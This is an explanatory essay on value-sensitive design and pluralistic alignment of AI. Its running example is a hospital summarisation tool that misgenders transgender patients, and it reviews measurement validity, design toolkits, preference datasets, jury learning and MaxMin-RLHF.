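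One way to resolve a conflict between values is to set a minimum threshold for each and reject any design that fails to meet them all. The hospital could require that every summary include the facts needed for safe treatment, and that no summary reveal a patient's gender history to someone who doesn't need it. Both designs above fail. A summary that mentions a uterus only when it is relevant to the visit could pass. Thresholds are easy to set arbitrarily, so it helps to base them on something outside the project, such as the law, professional standards or a clear moral duty. Several designs may also meet all the thresholds, or none may.

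Trade-offs let a gain in one value make up for a loss in another. This requires comparing the values, and it is hard to say how many unwanted disclosures are as bad as one missed diagnosis. Ranking the designs separately on each value is not enough. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no general method can combine such rankings into an overall ranking while meeting a few modest conditions, one of which is that no single ranking always decides the result. Cost-benefit analysis avoids the problem by putting a price on everything, but many people would refuse to put a price on a patient's safety or dignity. Trade-offs are easier to defend between designs that have already met the thresholds. For example, the hospital might accept that doctors need an extra click to see a patient's surgical history.

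Redefining a value can sometimes remove the conflict. In the 1990s, refrigerator makers had to replace coolants that damaged the ozone layer. At first they took safety to mean a coolant that didn't burn, which ruled out some that were better for the climate. They later took it to mean a low risk of explosion for the whole refrigerator, which they could achieve with a flammable coolant. In the hospital's case, clinical accuracy conflicts with respect for a transgender man if it means stating his sex, but much less if it means listing the organs and treatments relevant to his care. The hospital could show this list only to staff who need it. Redefining a value can also weaken it, so the team should check with clinicians that the list includes everything they used to infer from sex.

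### Value dams and flows

Stakeholders may also disagree about a design, and VSD offers the method of value dams and flows for such cases. *Towards Value-Sensitive Learning Analytics Design* (Chen and Zhu, 2019) explains that the team drops a feature if even a small percentage of stakeholders strongly object to it (a dam), and can accept one if enough stakeholders react favourably (a flow). For example, a coloured "transgender" banner on the summary might be a dam, and a pronoun next to the patient's name might be a flow.

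Whether the method protects minorities depends on how the team counts objections. Suppose the team surveys 500 patients and staff, five of them transgender, and treats a feature as a dam if 5% strongly object. That takes 25 people, so the transgender respondents could not stop the banner on their own even if all five objected. Counting objections within each affected group solves this problem.

Letting any stakeholder group block a feature also creates a problem, because staff who object to recording pronouns at all could use that power. Van de Poel holds that designers should look for the reasons behind a stakeholder's view before giving it weight. For example, a doctor who says that hiding surgical history could harm patients has given a reason that the team can investigate.

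A value hierarchy can also show where people disagree. They may dispute whether a value is relevant, how important it is, what it means or what it requires. In the project by Sitaram and colleagues, some German speakers supported writing an asterisk inside nouns to include all genders, while others objected that it was not standard German. The revised instructions allowed the asterisk only if the user had already used it. Such a compromise is possible when people disagree about a requirement, but it would not satisfy someone who thinks software should ignore a person's stated gender.

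### Whether the test measures respect

Respect can't be measured directly, so the hospital has to infer it from something observable, such as the share of summaries with a wrong pronoun. Construct validity is the extent to which a measure captures what it is named after. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, illustrate a failure of this with software that selected American patients for extra care. It was meant to find the patients with the greatest needs, but it predicted their costs. Black patients had less access to care, so their care cost less than that of equally ill white patients, and only 18% of the patients one such program selected were Black.

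Jacobs and Wallach distinguish seven aspects of construct validity. The table applies them to a simple measure, the share of summaries with a wrong pronoun.

| Aspect | Question | Wrong pronouns as a measure of disrespect |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the results look plausible? | Yes, more wrong pronouns usually mean less respect |
| Content validity | Does the measure cover the whole idea? | No, it misses former names and nouns such as "lady" |
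| Convergent validity | Does it agree with other good measures of the same thing? | Doubtful, since existing tests of misgendering often disagree |
| Discriminant validity | Does it also pick up something else? | Yes, if it counts a "he" that refers to the patient's husband |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related facts? | The hospital could compare it with patients' complaints |
| Hypothesis validity | Does it support what people have reason to believe about the subject? | It should be linked to lower trust, which patients have described in interviews |
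| Consequential validity | What happens when people use it? | Developers may make the tool avoid pronouns |

*Agree to Disagree?* (Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues, 2025) examined convergent validity by adapting three tests of misgendering so that each could run in two ways. In one, the researchers calculated which pronoun a model assigned the highest probability in a given sentence. In the other, the model continued the text itself, and a program checked the first pronoun it produced. Across six openly available models, the two methods gave conflicting results in 20.2% of cases, and in 24.2% of cases with "xe".

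Two of the researchers then read 2,400 continuations and found that the program had sometimes missed a wrong pronoun later in the text or counted a pronoun that referred to somebody else. Models also often avoided pronouns by repeating a name or occupation. Some models still described Elizabeth as a girl after being told that Elizabeth's pronouns were "he/him/his", which a pronoun count would miss.

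Subramonian and colleagues recommend testing a model in the way people will use it. On MISGENDERED, models only fill in a missing pronoun, so the hospital can't judge from recent models' high scores how often they would misgender patients in a summary. The hospital's own test is better for this because its readers check the names, nouns and pronouns in whole summaries. The hospital should also record how often each group's summaries contain no pronoun.

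A measure should also be reliable, which means it gives similar results when nothing relevant has changed. Jacobs and Wallach mention a respected New York teacher who scored 6 out of 100 on a measure of effectiveness one year and 96 the next. A language model's answers can also vary from one attempt to another, and in the MISGENDERED test Subramonian and colleagues found the most variation for the pronoun "xe". The hospital should therefore have the tool summarise each record several times.

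Using another AI model to check the summaries would be cheaper, but Sitaram and colleagues found that GPT-4o judged misgendering poorly. On a scale where 1 is perfect, its agreement with human readers was 0.42 for assumed genders and only 0.14 for wrong ones. The human readers' agreement with one another averaged 0.75 across all the measures. Repeating the check with the same model might not help. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) explains that random errors make a measure unreliable, while systematic errors make it invalid. Repetition averages out random errors but does not correct systematic ones, such as always overlooking the word "lady".

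The checker's error rate can also differ between groups. Xue and colleagues trained software to detect stigmatising language, including misgendering, in hospital notes. The share of acceptable notes it wrongly flagged differed by about 16 percentage points between transgender, non-binary and other gender-diverse patients and all other patients. Using a different cut-off for each group reduced the gap to about 7 points with similar overall accuracy.

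### Objections to measuring values

Many people will feel that turning respect into a list of fields and error rates loses something. In the interviews about health records, some patients had clinicians who used the right pronouns in person and the wrong ones in their notes. A doctor could also be contemptuous in person, and a summary with perfect pronouns would do little for that patient. Physicists can check a thermometer against well-tested theories of heat, but there is no comparable theory for checking a measure of respect.

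This is a good reason not to call the tool "respectful" just because it passed a test, but a weaker reason not to specify the value, since the software will refer to patients somehow whether or not anyone has decided how. A written hierarchy at least lets patients see what the team decided and object to it. The hospital can also ask transgender patients to read sample summaries without a checklist, and revise the requirements if the patients find problems the test missed.

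Another objection is that people can understand the same value differently. Someone might argue that respect means treating everyone alike, so the tool should write "the patient" for everybody. This would prevent wrong pronouns, but Sitaram and colleagues count neutral language as misgendering if the writer knows that the person uses gendered pronouns. No experiment can settle which understanding of respect is right.

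A well-known dispute over COMPAS, software that American courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending, had the same structure. Critics showed that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants. Its maker replied that Black and white defendants rated high-risk were equally likely to reoffend. Researchers then proved that a system like COMPAS can't be fair in both senses if the groups reoffend at different rates. Jacobs and Wallach argue that such disputes are about values, and that their mathematical appearance keeps the people affected out of them. They recommend stating which conception of fairness a measure uses.

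People may also agree on a requirement for different reasons. A doctor who thinks that only biological sex matters in medicine and a patient who wants the right pronouns could both support separate fields for sex and pronouns. But if they disagree about what the summary should say, somebody has to decide.

The most important practical objection is that people game a measure once something depends on it. When American school districts judged teachers by how much their pupils' test scores improved, some schools manipulated the scores and teachers taught to the test. A developer paid to reduce wrong pronouns could bring the error rate to zero by having the tool avoid pronouns, either for all patients or only for those who use "xe".

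The test is harder to game if the hospital uses several measures that no single trick can satisfy. For example, it could compare how often the tool uses any pronoun for each group. If 90% of summaries about cisgender women contain "she" but only 10% of those about patients who use "xe" contain any pronoun, the tool is avoiding the difficult cases. The hospital should also keep the test records secret from the developer and replace them regularly. This costs money because people have to write and check the new records, but a hospital that cuts this spending will gradually become unable to tell whether the tool has improved or the developer has tuned it to the test.

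## Development methods that work from values, and what they have changed

The hospital had one tool and a few values to consider, but an organisation that builds software all year needs a procedure for deciding when to look for values, whom to ask and what to do with the answers. Several groups have written such procedures. Most of the evidence about them concerns what designers think and write down, and much less concerns the software itself.

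### Value-sensitive algorithm design

Haiyi Zhu and colleagues proposed value-sensitive algorithm design in 2018. *Keeping Community in the Loop* (2020), a later study of Wikipedia contributors' values, describes the method's three emphases: developers work with stakeholders early on to learn their values, use those values to guide specific design choices, and judge the result by its acceptability and wider effects as well as its accuracy.

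The process has five stages:

1. Study earlier research and survey stakeholders to learn what they value and where their interests conflict.
2. Choose algorithms and build prototypes.
3. Agree with stakeholders how to introduce the system and collect feedback.
4. Deploy the system and refine it in response to the feedback.
5. Evaluate whether stakeholders accept the system, how accurate it is and how it affects the community.

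Zhu's team tried this on Wikipedia, where volunteers form groups called WikiProjects to look after articles on a shared topic. The team wanted software that would suggest new members to these groups. Chen and Zhu report that the team surveyed 59 members of 17 WikiProjects and learned, among other things, that organisers wanted to keep control of recruitment. The system therefore made its suggestions to the organisers and left the invitations to them. The third stage mattered too, because Wikipedia editors often resist research projects, some of which have violated the community's values.

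The team built four algorithms. The first counted an editor's changes to articles within a project's scope, and the second compared the editor's whole history with the project's topic. The third measured the editor's social connections to current members. The fourth used collaborative filtering, which online shops use to recommend what similar customers bought.

A WikiProject may gain most from experienced editors, but Wikipedia also needs to keep beginners, so the system had to suggest both. This is difficult because all four algorithms rely on an editor's past activity, and beginners have almost none. A team that cared only about accuracy would have had a reason to leave beginners out, much as the makers of a classifier have little reason to start with a small group.

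The case shows that a survey of values can shape a working system. Its weak point is that one aim was to learn what would motivate new editors to join, but the people who answered already belonged to WikiProjects. They may guess well what would motivate newcomers, but joining had already worked for them.

### Changing VSD for systems that learn

In 2021 the philosophers Steven Umbrello and Ibo van de Poel proposed three changes to VSD for AI. They worried that people may not understand how a machine learning system arrived at what it learned, and that the system may change after release and lose the values its makers gave it, as Microsoft's Tay did.

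Their first change is to start from an existing set of principles for socially beneficial AI and treat these as norms from which a team can derive requirements. The second is to separate the values a design should promote from those it must respect. Their example is a Covid-19 contact-tracing app, which could promote public health but would also have to respect users' privacy. The separation helps small groups, because a team that lumps all values together can more easily let a benefit to most users excuse a harm to a few.

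The third change is to continue the process for the system's whole life. The team monitors the system after release and redesigns it if it has unintended effects. This is sensible, but ordinary monitoring can easily miss a small group. Suppose the hospital's tool writes 2,000 summaries a month, ten of them about patients who use a neopronoun, and an update makes it get one in ten of these wrong. If staff check a random 5% of all summaries, they will read one about such a patient every two months on average, and find an error about once every 20 months. If they check all ten each month, they will find an error about once a month.

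Umbrello and van de Poel used the app to illustrate their proposal, not to test it, so the example doesn't show whether a team that followed their advice would have built a better app than one that didn't.

### Value-based engineering

Value-based engineering puts similar ideas into the form of a technical standard. IEEE, an international association of engineers, began work on its standard 7000 in 2016 and released it in 2021. In November 2022 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) adopted it as ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000. Value-based engineering, which grew out of Sarah Spiekermann's work, is a practical way of following the standard. It has three stages:

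1. The team describes how the system would work and in what setting, lists the stakeholders, and checks whether the project is legally, socially, environmentally and ethically feasible. It also works out how much control it would have over outside partners.
2. The team explores values by asking about harms and benefits, effects on people's character, and duties, and by considering the ethics of the local culture. It groups the answers by value and ranks the groups.
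3. The team turns the highest-ranked groups into "ethical value requirements", and those into requirements for the system. It uses a threat analysis for a low-risk system and a more detailed impact assessment for a high-risk one.

Throughout, the team keeps its reasoning open to inspection, stays in touch with stakeholders and involves top management. The check on partners matters for AI because a company that builds a product on someone else's language model usually can't change how that model was trained. Under the method, an organisation should also consider dropping a system if it can't resolve the ethical problems. This goes further than van de Poel's value hierarchy, which did not cover whether the hens' cage should be built at all.

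If a team ranks values in the second stage by how many people raised them, a small group's concern, such as one raised by five transgender residents, will be near the bottom, however serious it is. Ranking by the severity of the harm would avoid this.

In October 2024 the City of Vienna announced that it would use the method to improve mein.wien, its web portal for residents. If a non-binary resident objected to letters from the portal that begin with "Mr" or "Ms", the team might record identity as the value at stake, require the portal to address people as they wish, and add a setting for this with a neutral default. Because the method links each requirement to its reason, an engineer who later wanted to delete the setting could see why it exists.

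Vienna also aimed for at least one certification against the standard. A certificate can show that an organisation followed the procedure or, since the Austrian standards body began certifying individuals in July 2024, that an employee knows it. Neither kind would show that the portal had improved for the residents who used to have trouble with it.

### What the published methods cover

These procedures are meant to cover a whole project, which is unusual. Most of the 51 methods that Shahin and colleagues surveyed help with requirements and design, but few help with implementation or testing. Thirty-two can be used with any value, and the other 19 are for one or two particular values.

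The survey covers methods published up to 2020, so it includes little on those designed for chatbots. The gap it found matters for exclusion because many decisions that exclude people are made late in development and look purely technical. For example, a programmer might store gender as a single bit, or an engineer might copy a blocklist from an earlier project. A team could interview all the right people at the start and still exclude some of them through decisions like these months later.

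One proposed remedy is to add values to the records that developers already keep. *Towards a Human Values Dashboard for Software Development* (Nurwidyantoro, Hussain and colleagues, 2021) describes a dashboard that would label each reported problem with the value it concerns. If a user complained that an app was not inclusive, the developer handling the complaint would see the label, and the project manager would see the number of such problems.

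The researchers built a mock-up of three static web pages, labelled some real problems from an open-source project by hand, and showed the mock-up to 15 software practitioners. The practitioners thought such a tool would be useful to managers, developers and testers. That is encouraging, but they were judging a tool that did not yet work. The mock-up also compared values by the number of reported problems, so a value that matters greatly to a few people would again look minor.

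### Finding values with ethical theories

A more substantial study has tested the questions in the second stage of value-based engineering. In *Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy* (2022), Kathrin Bednar and Spiekermann had 71 master's students in information systems analyse one of three products: an app for bicycle couriers, a talking teddy bear or an online platform for seeing a doctor. The students first took a short course on three ethical theories, then answered a question drawn from each.

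| Theory | Question, in short | Ideas about values |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | What consequences could widespread use have for direct and indirect stakeholders? | 583 |
| Virtue ethics | What could it do to their character? | 386 |
| Deontology (the ethics of duty) | Which of your own principles, fit to be a universal law, would it support or harm? | 295 |

The students' ideas varied with the ethical theory they used. Of the 47 virtues they named, 44 came up when they used virtue ethics, including the courage a child might lose by always having a digital companion. Deontology produced the highest share of values that are good in themselves, such as freedom and equality. The students' ideas also covered nearly all of the 11 themes that an earlier review had found in 84 published guidelines for AI, and went well beyond them.

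Bednar and Spiekermann conclude that teams should look for values in the particular product instead of relying on a ready-made list. Their results support this only in part. All the students answered the questions in the same order, with those about duty last, so the order may explain some of the differences between the theories. No separate group looked for values without the theories, so it is hard to say how much philosophy added beyond several rounds of careful thought.

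The students also missed things that a list might have caught. About half their ideas concerned the individual's own good, only about a tenth concerned society, and almost none concerned the natural environment. For each product, fewer than a fifth of participants named identity, one of VSD's thirteen values, even though a platform for seeing a doctor has to store patients' names and decide how to address them. It seems best to use both approaches, starting with the open questions so that the list doesn't narrow people's thinking.

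This study measured designers' reflection. The students suggested product features, but nobody built them. The students also didn't ask any couriers, children or patients what mattered to them, so the study can't show whether the theories help a team notice a group its members know nothing about.

### Toolkits for AI developers

Toolkits are a lighter alternative to a full procedure. They are usually sets of cards, worksheets or web pages that prompt a team to think about ethical questions. Many exist, but it is unclear how many people use them. To choose toolkits for their 2023 workshops, Sadek and colleagues started with 63 and narrowed them to 21 that were meant for technical staff and did not come from regulators. Only six of these showed signs of recent use, such as appearing in practitioners' resource lists.

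The researchers picked two toolkits, one from Nokia with 20 cards and one from MIT with seven. They asked 17 early-career AI researchers to list what a team should do to make a health chatbot responsible. Eight participants started with the Nokia toolkit and nine with the MIT toolkit.

| Order | Ideas with the Nokia toolkit | Ideas with the MIT toolkit |
|---|---|---|
| Nokia first | 84 | 35 |
| MIT first | 69 | 42 |

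Participants produced about twice as many ideas with the Nokia toolkit as with the MIT toolkit (153 against 77), and a wider range of them. But the Nokia toolkit had nearly three times as many cards, and the MIT toolkit led to more ideas per card (11 against fewer than eight). The comparison may therefore show mainly that people write more when they get more prompts. Every participant used a toolkit, so the experiment can't show how many ideas they would have had without one.

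Participants' complaints are at least as informative as the counts. The Nokia toolkit has boxes for answers and a progress bar, and one participant pointed out that it would respond "well done" to anything typed into the boxes. Another said that a toolkit kept asking whether they had considered something, and that the honest answer was "no, and I didn't have time to". One Nokia card recommends disaggregated evaluation, which means checking a system's performance in different groups. A team that did this might well discover that its chatbot misgenders people, but the progress bar would show the same progress for a team that typed "yes" without checking.

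Like the study of ethical theories, these workshops measured ideas and opinions. The health chatbot was fictional, so there was no finished product to examine and no effect on patients to measure.

### Toolkits for designers

*Developing an AI Concept Envisioning Toolkit to Support Reflective Juxtaposition of Values and Harms* (Sinlapanuntakul, Moon and colleagues, 2026) presents a toolkit of 24 cards for designers, each about a value and the harms connected with it. Fourteen cards cover values that a design should enable and ten cover values that it should safeguard, a distinction borrowed from Umbrello and van de Poel. Designers place conflicting cards next to each other and have to decide what to do about the conflict.

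Thirty designers watched videos about the first version and rated it 6.47 out of 7 for usefulness, but only 5.57 for how likely they were to adopt it. Twenty-six were put off by having to leave their usual software to use a separate website. Many also objected to the sliders for scoring each value, because it was hard to say how a 5 for trust differed from a 6. The researchers removed the sliders and moved the cards to an online whiteboard that many designers already use.

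Twelve other designers then spent about 45 minutes using the new version to sketch an AI product for either students or city residents. Some changed their plans a good deal. One had designed a personalised news feed for each resident of a neighbourhood, then wondered whether people who each saw a different picture of the neighbourhood were really living together. The designer kept the personal feeds and added a shared one. Another had planned software that would suggest breaks to students when it detected stress, and restructured the idea after asking who should make that decision.

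The researchers also report that designers who looked at the harm cards in the first ten minutes made an average of 3.26 substantial revisions, compared with 1.84 for those who looked later. They take this as a sign that teams should think about harm early. However, the designers chose when to look at the cards, and those who looked early had more time left to revise. The averages are also puzzling, because no group of 11 or fewer people could average either figure if each designer made a whole number of revisions. The researchers either counted in some other way or made an error.

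This study measured reflection and changes to early concepts, not just the number of ideas. It had no comparison group, and no concept became a product. The researchers acknowledge that their toolkit does not cover datasets, where much of the exclusion of small groups begins. A designer could use every card without learning that a data filter had removed most of a community's writing.

A companion study looked at how designers work with a value when they have less support. Sinlapanuntakul, Dangol and colleagues (2026), in *How Designers Envision Value-Oriented AI Design Concepts with Generative AI*, gave 18 designers 20 minutes to sketch an AI product to help designers with their work. Each picked one value from a list of ten and could use chatbots for ideas. The researchers stress that this was not a VSD process, since nobody studied stakeholders or weighed several values against each other.

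Sixteen of the 18 designers had trouble making their value concrete. One wanted to support users' creativity but couldn't say what that meant for the interface. Explaining a value to a chatbot sometimes helped, as when another designer realised that by "creativity" they meant making unexpected connections between distant ideas. But the chatbots' suggestions could sound so competent that designers accepted them too soon. One later admitted that they had let a chatbot define what was possible for another AI.

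Designers chose efficiency most often, although the list also included identity, privacy and autonomy. The researchers suggest that AI tools have narrowed designers' imagination, because efficiency is what these tools already offer. A simpler explanation is that the brief asked for something to help designers at work, and busy people tend to want help that saves time. Either way, designers who are free to choose a value may not choose one that matters most to a minority. This study, too, measured reflection and rough sketches.

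### Documents and changed systems

A common objection to all these methods is that they produce documents instead of changed systems. Value-based engineering produces a register of values and a policy statement, and the Nokia toolkit turns a team's answers into a PDF. A company could complete all these documents and still release the same product it would have released without them. The documents might even do harm if they persuade managers or customers that somebody has dealt with the problem.

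The studies of students and designers can't answer this objection, because none of them followed an idea through to a finished product. Documents do matter when somebody has to act on them. A written requirement gives testers something to check, and residents or regulators something to quote when the software fails to meet it. This applies much less to a list of ideas from a workshop.

Methods that work from values have changed some systems. In the cookie project, Friedman's team altered a working browser, and on Wikipedia the organisers' wish for control determined what the recommendation software was allowed to do. The best example is the work by Sitaram and colleagues, who consulted native speakers about their instructions for a model and then showed that these instructions substantially reduced misgendering in its meeting summaries.

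That study measured a product's behaviour on a problem that particularly affects gender minorities, which the toolkit studies did not do. It did not measure effects on real people, because the meetings were fictional. It also compared having instructions with having none, so it doesn't show how much the consultation contributed. Perhaps a few engineers could have written equally good instructions on their own.

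A study of outcomes for an excluded group would be harder to run, but possible. Researchers could give a dozen or more teams the same brief, such as building a clinic's appointment system, and have half of them follow a values method while the others spent the same time on ordinary development. Transgender and cisgender volunteers would then try to book appointments without knowing which kind of team had built each system. The researchers would count how many people in each group gave up, received a letter in the wrong name or failed to get the care they asked for. The study would need that many teams because teams differ in skill, and with only two or three, those differences could hide any effect of the method.

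A cheaper option is to take measurements before and after an organisation adopts a method it was going to adopt anyway. Vienna could count how many residents fail to complete a task on its portal now, and count again after the redesign. The portal has no good reason to store every resident's gender identity, so the city would have to recruit volunteers from the groups it wanted to know about. It would have to recruit them before the redesign, because afterwards nobody could measure how well the old portal had served them.

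## Training models on the values of several groups

A developer can also put values into the model itself by changing whose judgements it learns from. Ordinary preference tuning pools everyone's ratings, so a small majority can decide nearly every reply, as in the example of the colleague who uses "xe". Researchers in pluralistic alignment look for ways to make one model, or one family of models, serve people with different values.

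### Ratings with identities attached

Many preference datasets record which reply raters preferred but not who the raters were, so a developer can't tell whether any of them were non-binary. None of the 28 people who supplied most of the ratings for an early Anthropic dataset were non-binary.

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, linked each rating of a chatbot's answer to a detailed profile of the person who gave it. They recruited 1,500 English-speaking online workers born in 75 countries. Participants described their values in their own words and then had six conversations with chatbots: two on any topic, two on something important to them and two on something controversial. Up to four of 21 models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "terrible" to "perfect".

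No model came close to being everyone's favourite. In the US sample, the most popular one would beat three randomly chosen rivals only 45% of the time. To test how much the choice of raters matters, the researchers let random panels of 100 participants pick the model they rated highest, then checked how well it suited other people. All-male panels tended to pick models that suited the US population less well than those picked by representative panels. All-white panels seemed to do better than representative ones for the population as a whole, so a company that looked only at the average would have preferred them, even though they seemed to do worse for people who weren't white.

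PRISM includes 21 non-binary people, or 1.4% of the sample. If they talked to the chatbots as much as other participants did, they had about 110 conversations in total and gave each model about 20 opening ratings, on very different subjects. That might be enough to reveal a model they all dislike, but it is very little evidence of what they want.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta's much larger Community Alignment dataset, which contains 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. For 2,582 of the prompts, at least ten people judged the same replies, so researchers can see where raters disagree.

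The larger dataset has fewer people outside the two main gender categories. The published percentages imply that about 12 of the 3,603 gave their gender as "other". The researchers also selected a subset of 2,215 people balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but only about four of them, all in Brazil, are in the "other" category. The gender balancing therefore applies mainly to the numbers of men and women. The ready-made prompts also left out politics and civil rights, where the values of gender minorities might differ most from other people's, although raters could raise these subjects in their own prompts.

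Before building the dataset, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the same five countries about which replies they preferred. Values varied widely within each country but little between countries. A model tuned to "French values" would therefore suit many French people badly, and there is no reason to expect transgender people's values to be more uniform.

### Replies that raters never see

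Recruiting the right raters doesn't help if none of the replies they compare is what they want. The survey offered people replies that reflected contrasting values. One contrast was between traditional and secular values, as in a religious and a secular way of consoling someone. The other was between survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, and self-expression. When 21 models answered the same requests in English, they leaned so consistently towards secular and self-expressive replies that they matched only 41% of people's preferences.

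Developers usually sample a model several times to get the replies that raters compare. In 60% to 80% of cases, four replies sampled this way included none that reflected traditional values, or none that reflected survival values. Similarly, if all four replies call a colleague "they", raters who would have chosen "xe" can't express that preference, no matter how many of them take part.

Zhang and colleagues got more varied replies by asking a single model to write four at once that represented diverse values. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of reply makes another of the same kind less likely. The share of sets with at least one reply expressing traditional values rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with one expressing survival values rose from 30% to 53%. The researchers then fine-tuned models towards one value at a time. Models fine-tuned on ordinary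 samples expressed the value better than the originals about half the time, which is no better than chance, compared with about 70% to 90% of the time for models fine-tuned on the more varied samples.

GPT-4o both picked the preferred replies and judged the results, so the experiment shows that a model can learn a preference from such data but not that people liked what it learned. The win rates measure only how well a reply expresses a value, so they would not show a loss of accuracy or safety.

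A request for "diverse values" may never produce a neopronoun unless somebody knows that the option matters and asks for it. The interviews in value-sensitive design are meant to uncover such needs. Some people's traditional values include the belief that there are only two genders, so a model that gets better at expressing those values could get worse at respecting non-binary people.

### Choosing a jury

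Once the data show who disagrees, someone has to decide how much each person's view should count. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, make that an explicit choice. Their software detects toxic comments, and works as follows:

1. A model learns to predict how each individual labeller would rate a comment, using the text, the labeller's earlier ratings and the groups they belong to.
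2. The person deploying the software fills the seats of a jury, normally 12, by specifying characteristics such as gender, race or politics.
3. The software repeatedly draws labellers who fit the description, predicts their ratings and averages them within each jury.
4. The verdict is the median of those averages.

The researchers trained the model on 107,620 comments rated by 17,280 people on a scale from 0 to 4. Its predictions of individuals' ratings were off by 0.61 on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier that makes one prediction for everyone. A version given people's groups but not their individual identities was off by 0.81. Most of the improvement therefore came from modelling individuals, which is good evidence that people within a group rate comments differently. For Black labellers, the average error fell from 1.12 to 0.65.

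Gordon and colleagues then asked moderators of online communities to compose juries. The 16 moderators whose answers the researchers could analyse gave non-binary people a share of jury seats 31.5 times their share of the original labellers. These juries changed about 14% of the verdicts, mostly on comments that had already divided the labellers, but this doesn't show that the verdicts improved. The published accuracy figures by gender cover only men and women, so the moderators gave non-binary people many seats without evidence that the software could predict their ratings well.

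The smallest groups may have no jurors at all, because the software won't let users select a group with too few labellers to fill its juries. In the moderators' study, the researchers had to remove an average of 4% of the requested juror descriptions because the dataset had too few people with those combinations of characteristics.

A few seats on the jury may also make no difference. Suppose members of the group would rate a comment containing a reclaimed insult 0, everyone else would rate it 2, and the software flags any comment with an average rating of at least 1. With three members on a jury of 12, the average is 1.5 and the comment is flagged. Members would need seven seats to prevent this. Gordon and colleagues suggest varying the jury by subject, so that a community could have more seats when a comment concerns it.

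Choosing jurors by identity does not guarantee that they will hold the expected opinions. In the survey by Jakesch and colleagues, people who had experienced discrimination did not rate fairness higher than others did. Someone could also deliberately choose prejudiced jurors and get a prejudiced classifier. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge this risk and recommend publishing the jury's composition, which would at least let the people affected object.

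### Training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty and colleagues base their method, MaxMin-RLHF, on the egalitarian idea that a society should do as much as possible for whoever is worst off. To sort raters into groups, the method starts with several reward models, assigns each rater to the one that best predicts their choices, retrains each model on the choices of its assigned raters, and repeats the assignment and retraining. At each step of the main training, it then finds the group with the lowest expected reward and adjusts the language model in that group's favour, with the usual penalty for moving too far from the reference model.

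Because the method groups people by what they choose, nobody has to disclose their gender. But the developer fixes the number of groups in advance. If there are only two, they will probably reflect the most common disagreement among raters, such as whether replies should be long or short. People who care about neopronouns would then be split between both groups.

Suppose the method does find them. As before, reply A calls the colleague "they" and reply B uses "xe". The majority chooses A with probability 0.7 and the minority chooses B with probability 0.9. In the Bradley–Terry model, the majority's reward for A exceeds its reward for B by ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85, and the minority's reward for B exceeds its reward for A by ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.20. Give each group's worse reply a score of zero and ignore the penalty. If the model gives B with probability p, the groups' average rewards are

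majority: 0.85 × (1 − p)

minority: 2.20 × p.

The lower of the two is as high as possible when they are equal, which happens at

p = 0.85 / (0.85 + 2.20) ≈ 0.28.

The model therefore gives B about 28% of the time, compared with about 0.08% when the ratings were pooled with a low penalty weight. The calculation does not use the size of the minority, so the result is the same whether the minority makes up 5% of raters or 0.05%.

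The weak point is the comparison between groups. Ratings show only how far apart a group places two replies, not where zero is on that group's scale, and the result depends heavily on where zero is set.

| How each group's rewards are scored | How often the model gives B |
|---|---|
| Worse reply = 0, better reply above 0 | 28% |
| Better reply = 0, worse reply below 0 | 72% |
| Worse reply = 0, better reply = 1 | 50% |

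The ratings give no reason to choose one row over another. The first row also has the odd consequence that a stronger preference would get the minority less of what it wants. If the minority chose B with probability 0.99 instead of 0.9, its gap would grow to 4.60 and the model would give B only 16% of the time, because each B would count for more.

The gaps also measure how consistently people choose, which may differ from how much the choice matters to them. A rater who finds "they" slightly easier to read could choose it as consistently as someone whose colleagues misgender them every day. Sliders like PRISM's record to some extent how strongly people feel, but Kirk and colleagues warn that scores are hard to compare between people. They suggest that asking people how much they would pay might have helped, though richer people can afford to pay more for something they care about less.

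Chakraborty and colleagues first tested the method on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. In their data, 80% of the simulated raters wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Ordinary training produced positive reviews that were too long for the minority, while MaxMin training produced reviews that were both positive and short. This was an easy case because one review can satisfy both groups, whereas a sentence can't use "they" and "xe" for the same person at once.

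They also tested a larger model with three pairs of groups whose tastes conflicted, again simulated by GPT-4. The table shows how often GPT-4 judged the trained model's reply to suit the minority better than the original model's. The headings give the ratio of majority to minority raters.

| Pair of groups | Ordinary training, 10:1 | Ordinary training, 1:1 | MaxMin training |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 45.1% | 52.0% | 60.0% |
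| Second | 46.0% | 54.0% | 56.0% |
| Third | 45.0% | 52.6% | 55.6% |

The majority did about as well with MaxMin training as with ordinary training. But the reward models for MaxMin seem to have learned from equal numbers of raters in each group, so the 1:1 column is the fairer comparison. The gains in that column are between 2 and 8 points on only 50 test prompts, and could be due to chance. Each group also had 30 raters in the training data, so the test can't show what would happen to a group with only two raters.

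Another objection is that the method helps any badly served group, whatever its members want. If a model refuses to write replies that insult transgender people, a few raters who prefer such replies would count as the worst-off group. The algorithm provides no way to identify which preferences to exclude, so the developer has to decide that before training.

### Adapting replies to each user

Personalisation avoids much of this by giving different people different replies. In the example, majority users would always get A and minority users B. The average reward would be 0.85 for the majority and 2.20 for the minority, compared with about 0.61 for each group under MaxMin training, and nobody would have to compare one group's satisfaction with another's. Personalisation seems clearly better than a compromise where a reply affects only the person who reads it.

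If a user who dislikes neopronouns asks for a biography of a colleague who uses them, a system personalised to that user would misgender the colleague, an indirect stakeholder who has given the system no ratings. This would reinforce the user's prejudice and help to spread it. Kirk and colleagues note more generally that some people's preferences for AI conflict with other people's interests.

Umbrello and van de Poel's distinction between values to promote and values to respect is useful here. An assistant could adapt the tone, length or religious outlook of its answers to the user, but refer to other people by the pronouns those people use for themselves. This limit might matter little to most users. PRISM's participants rated the importance of factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness between 86 and 89 out of 100 on average, but rated having a model reflect their values at only 54.

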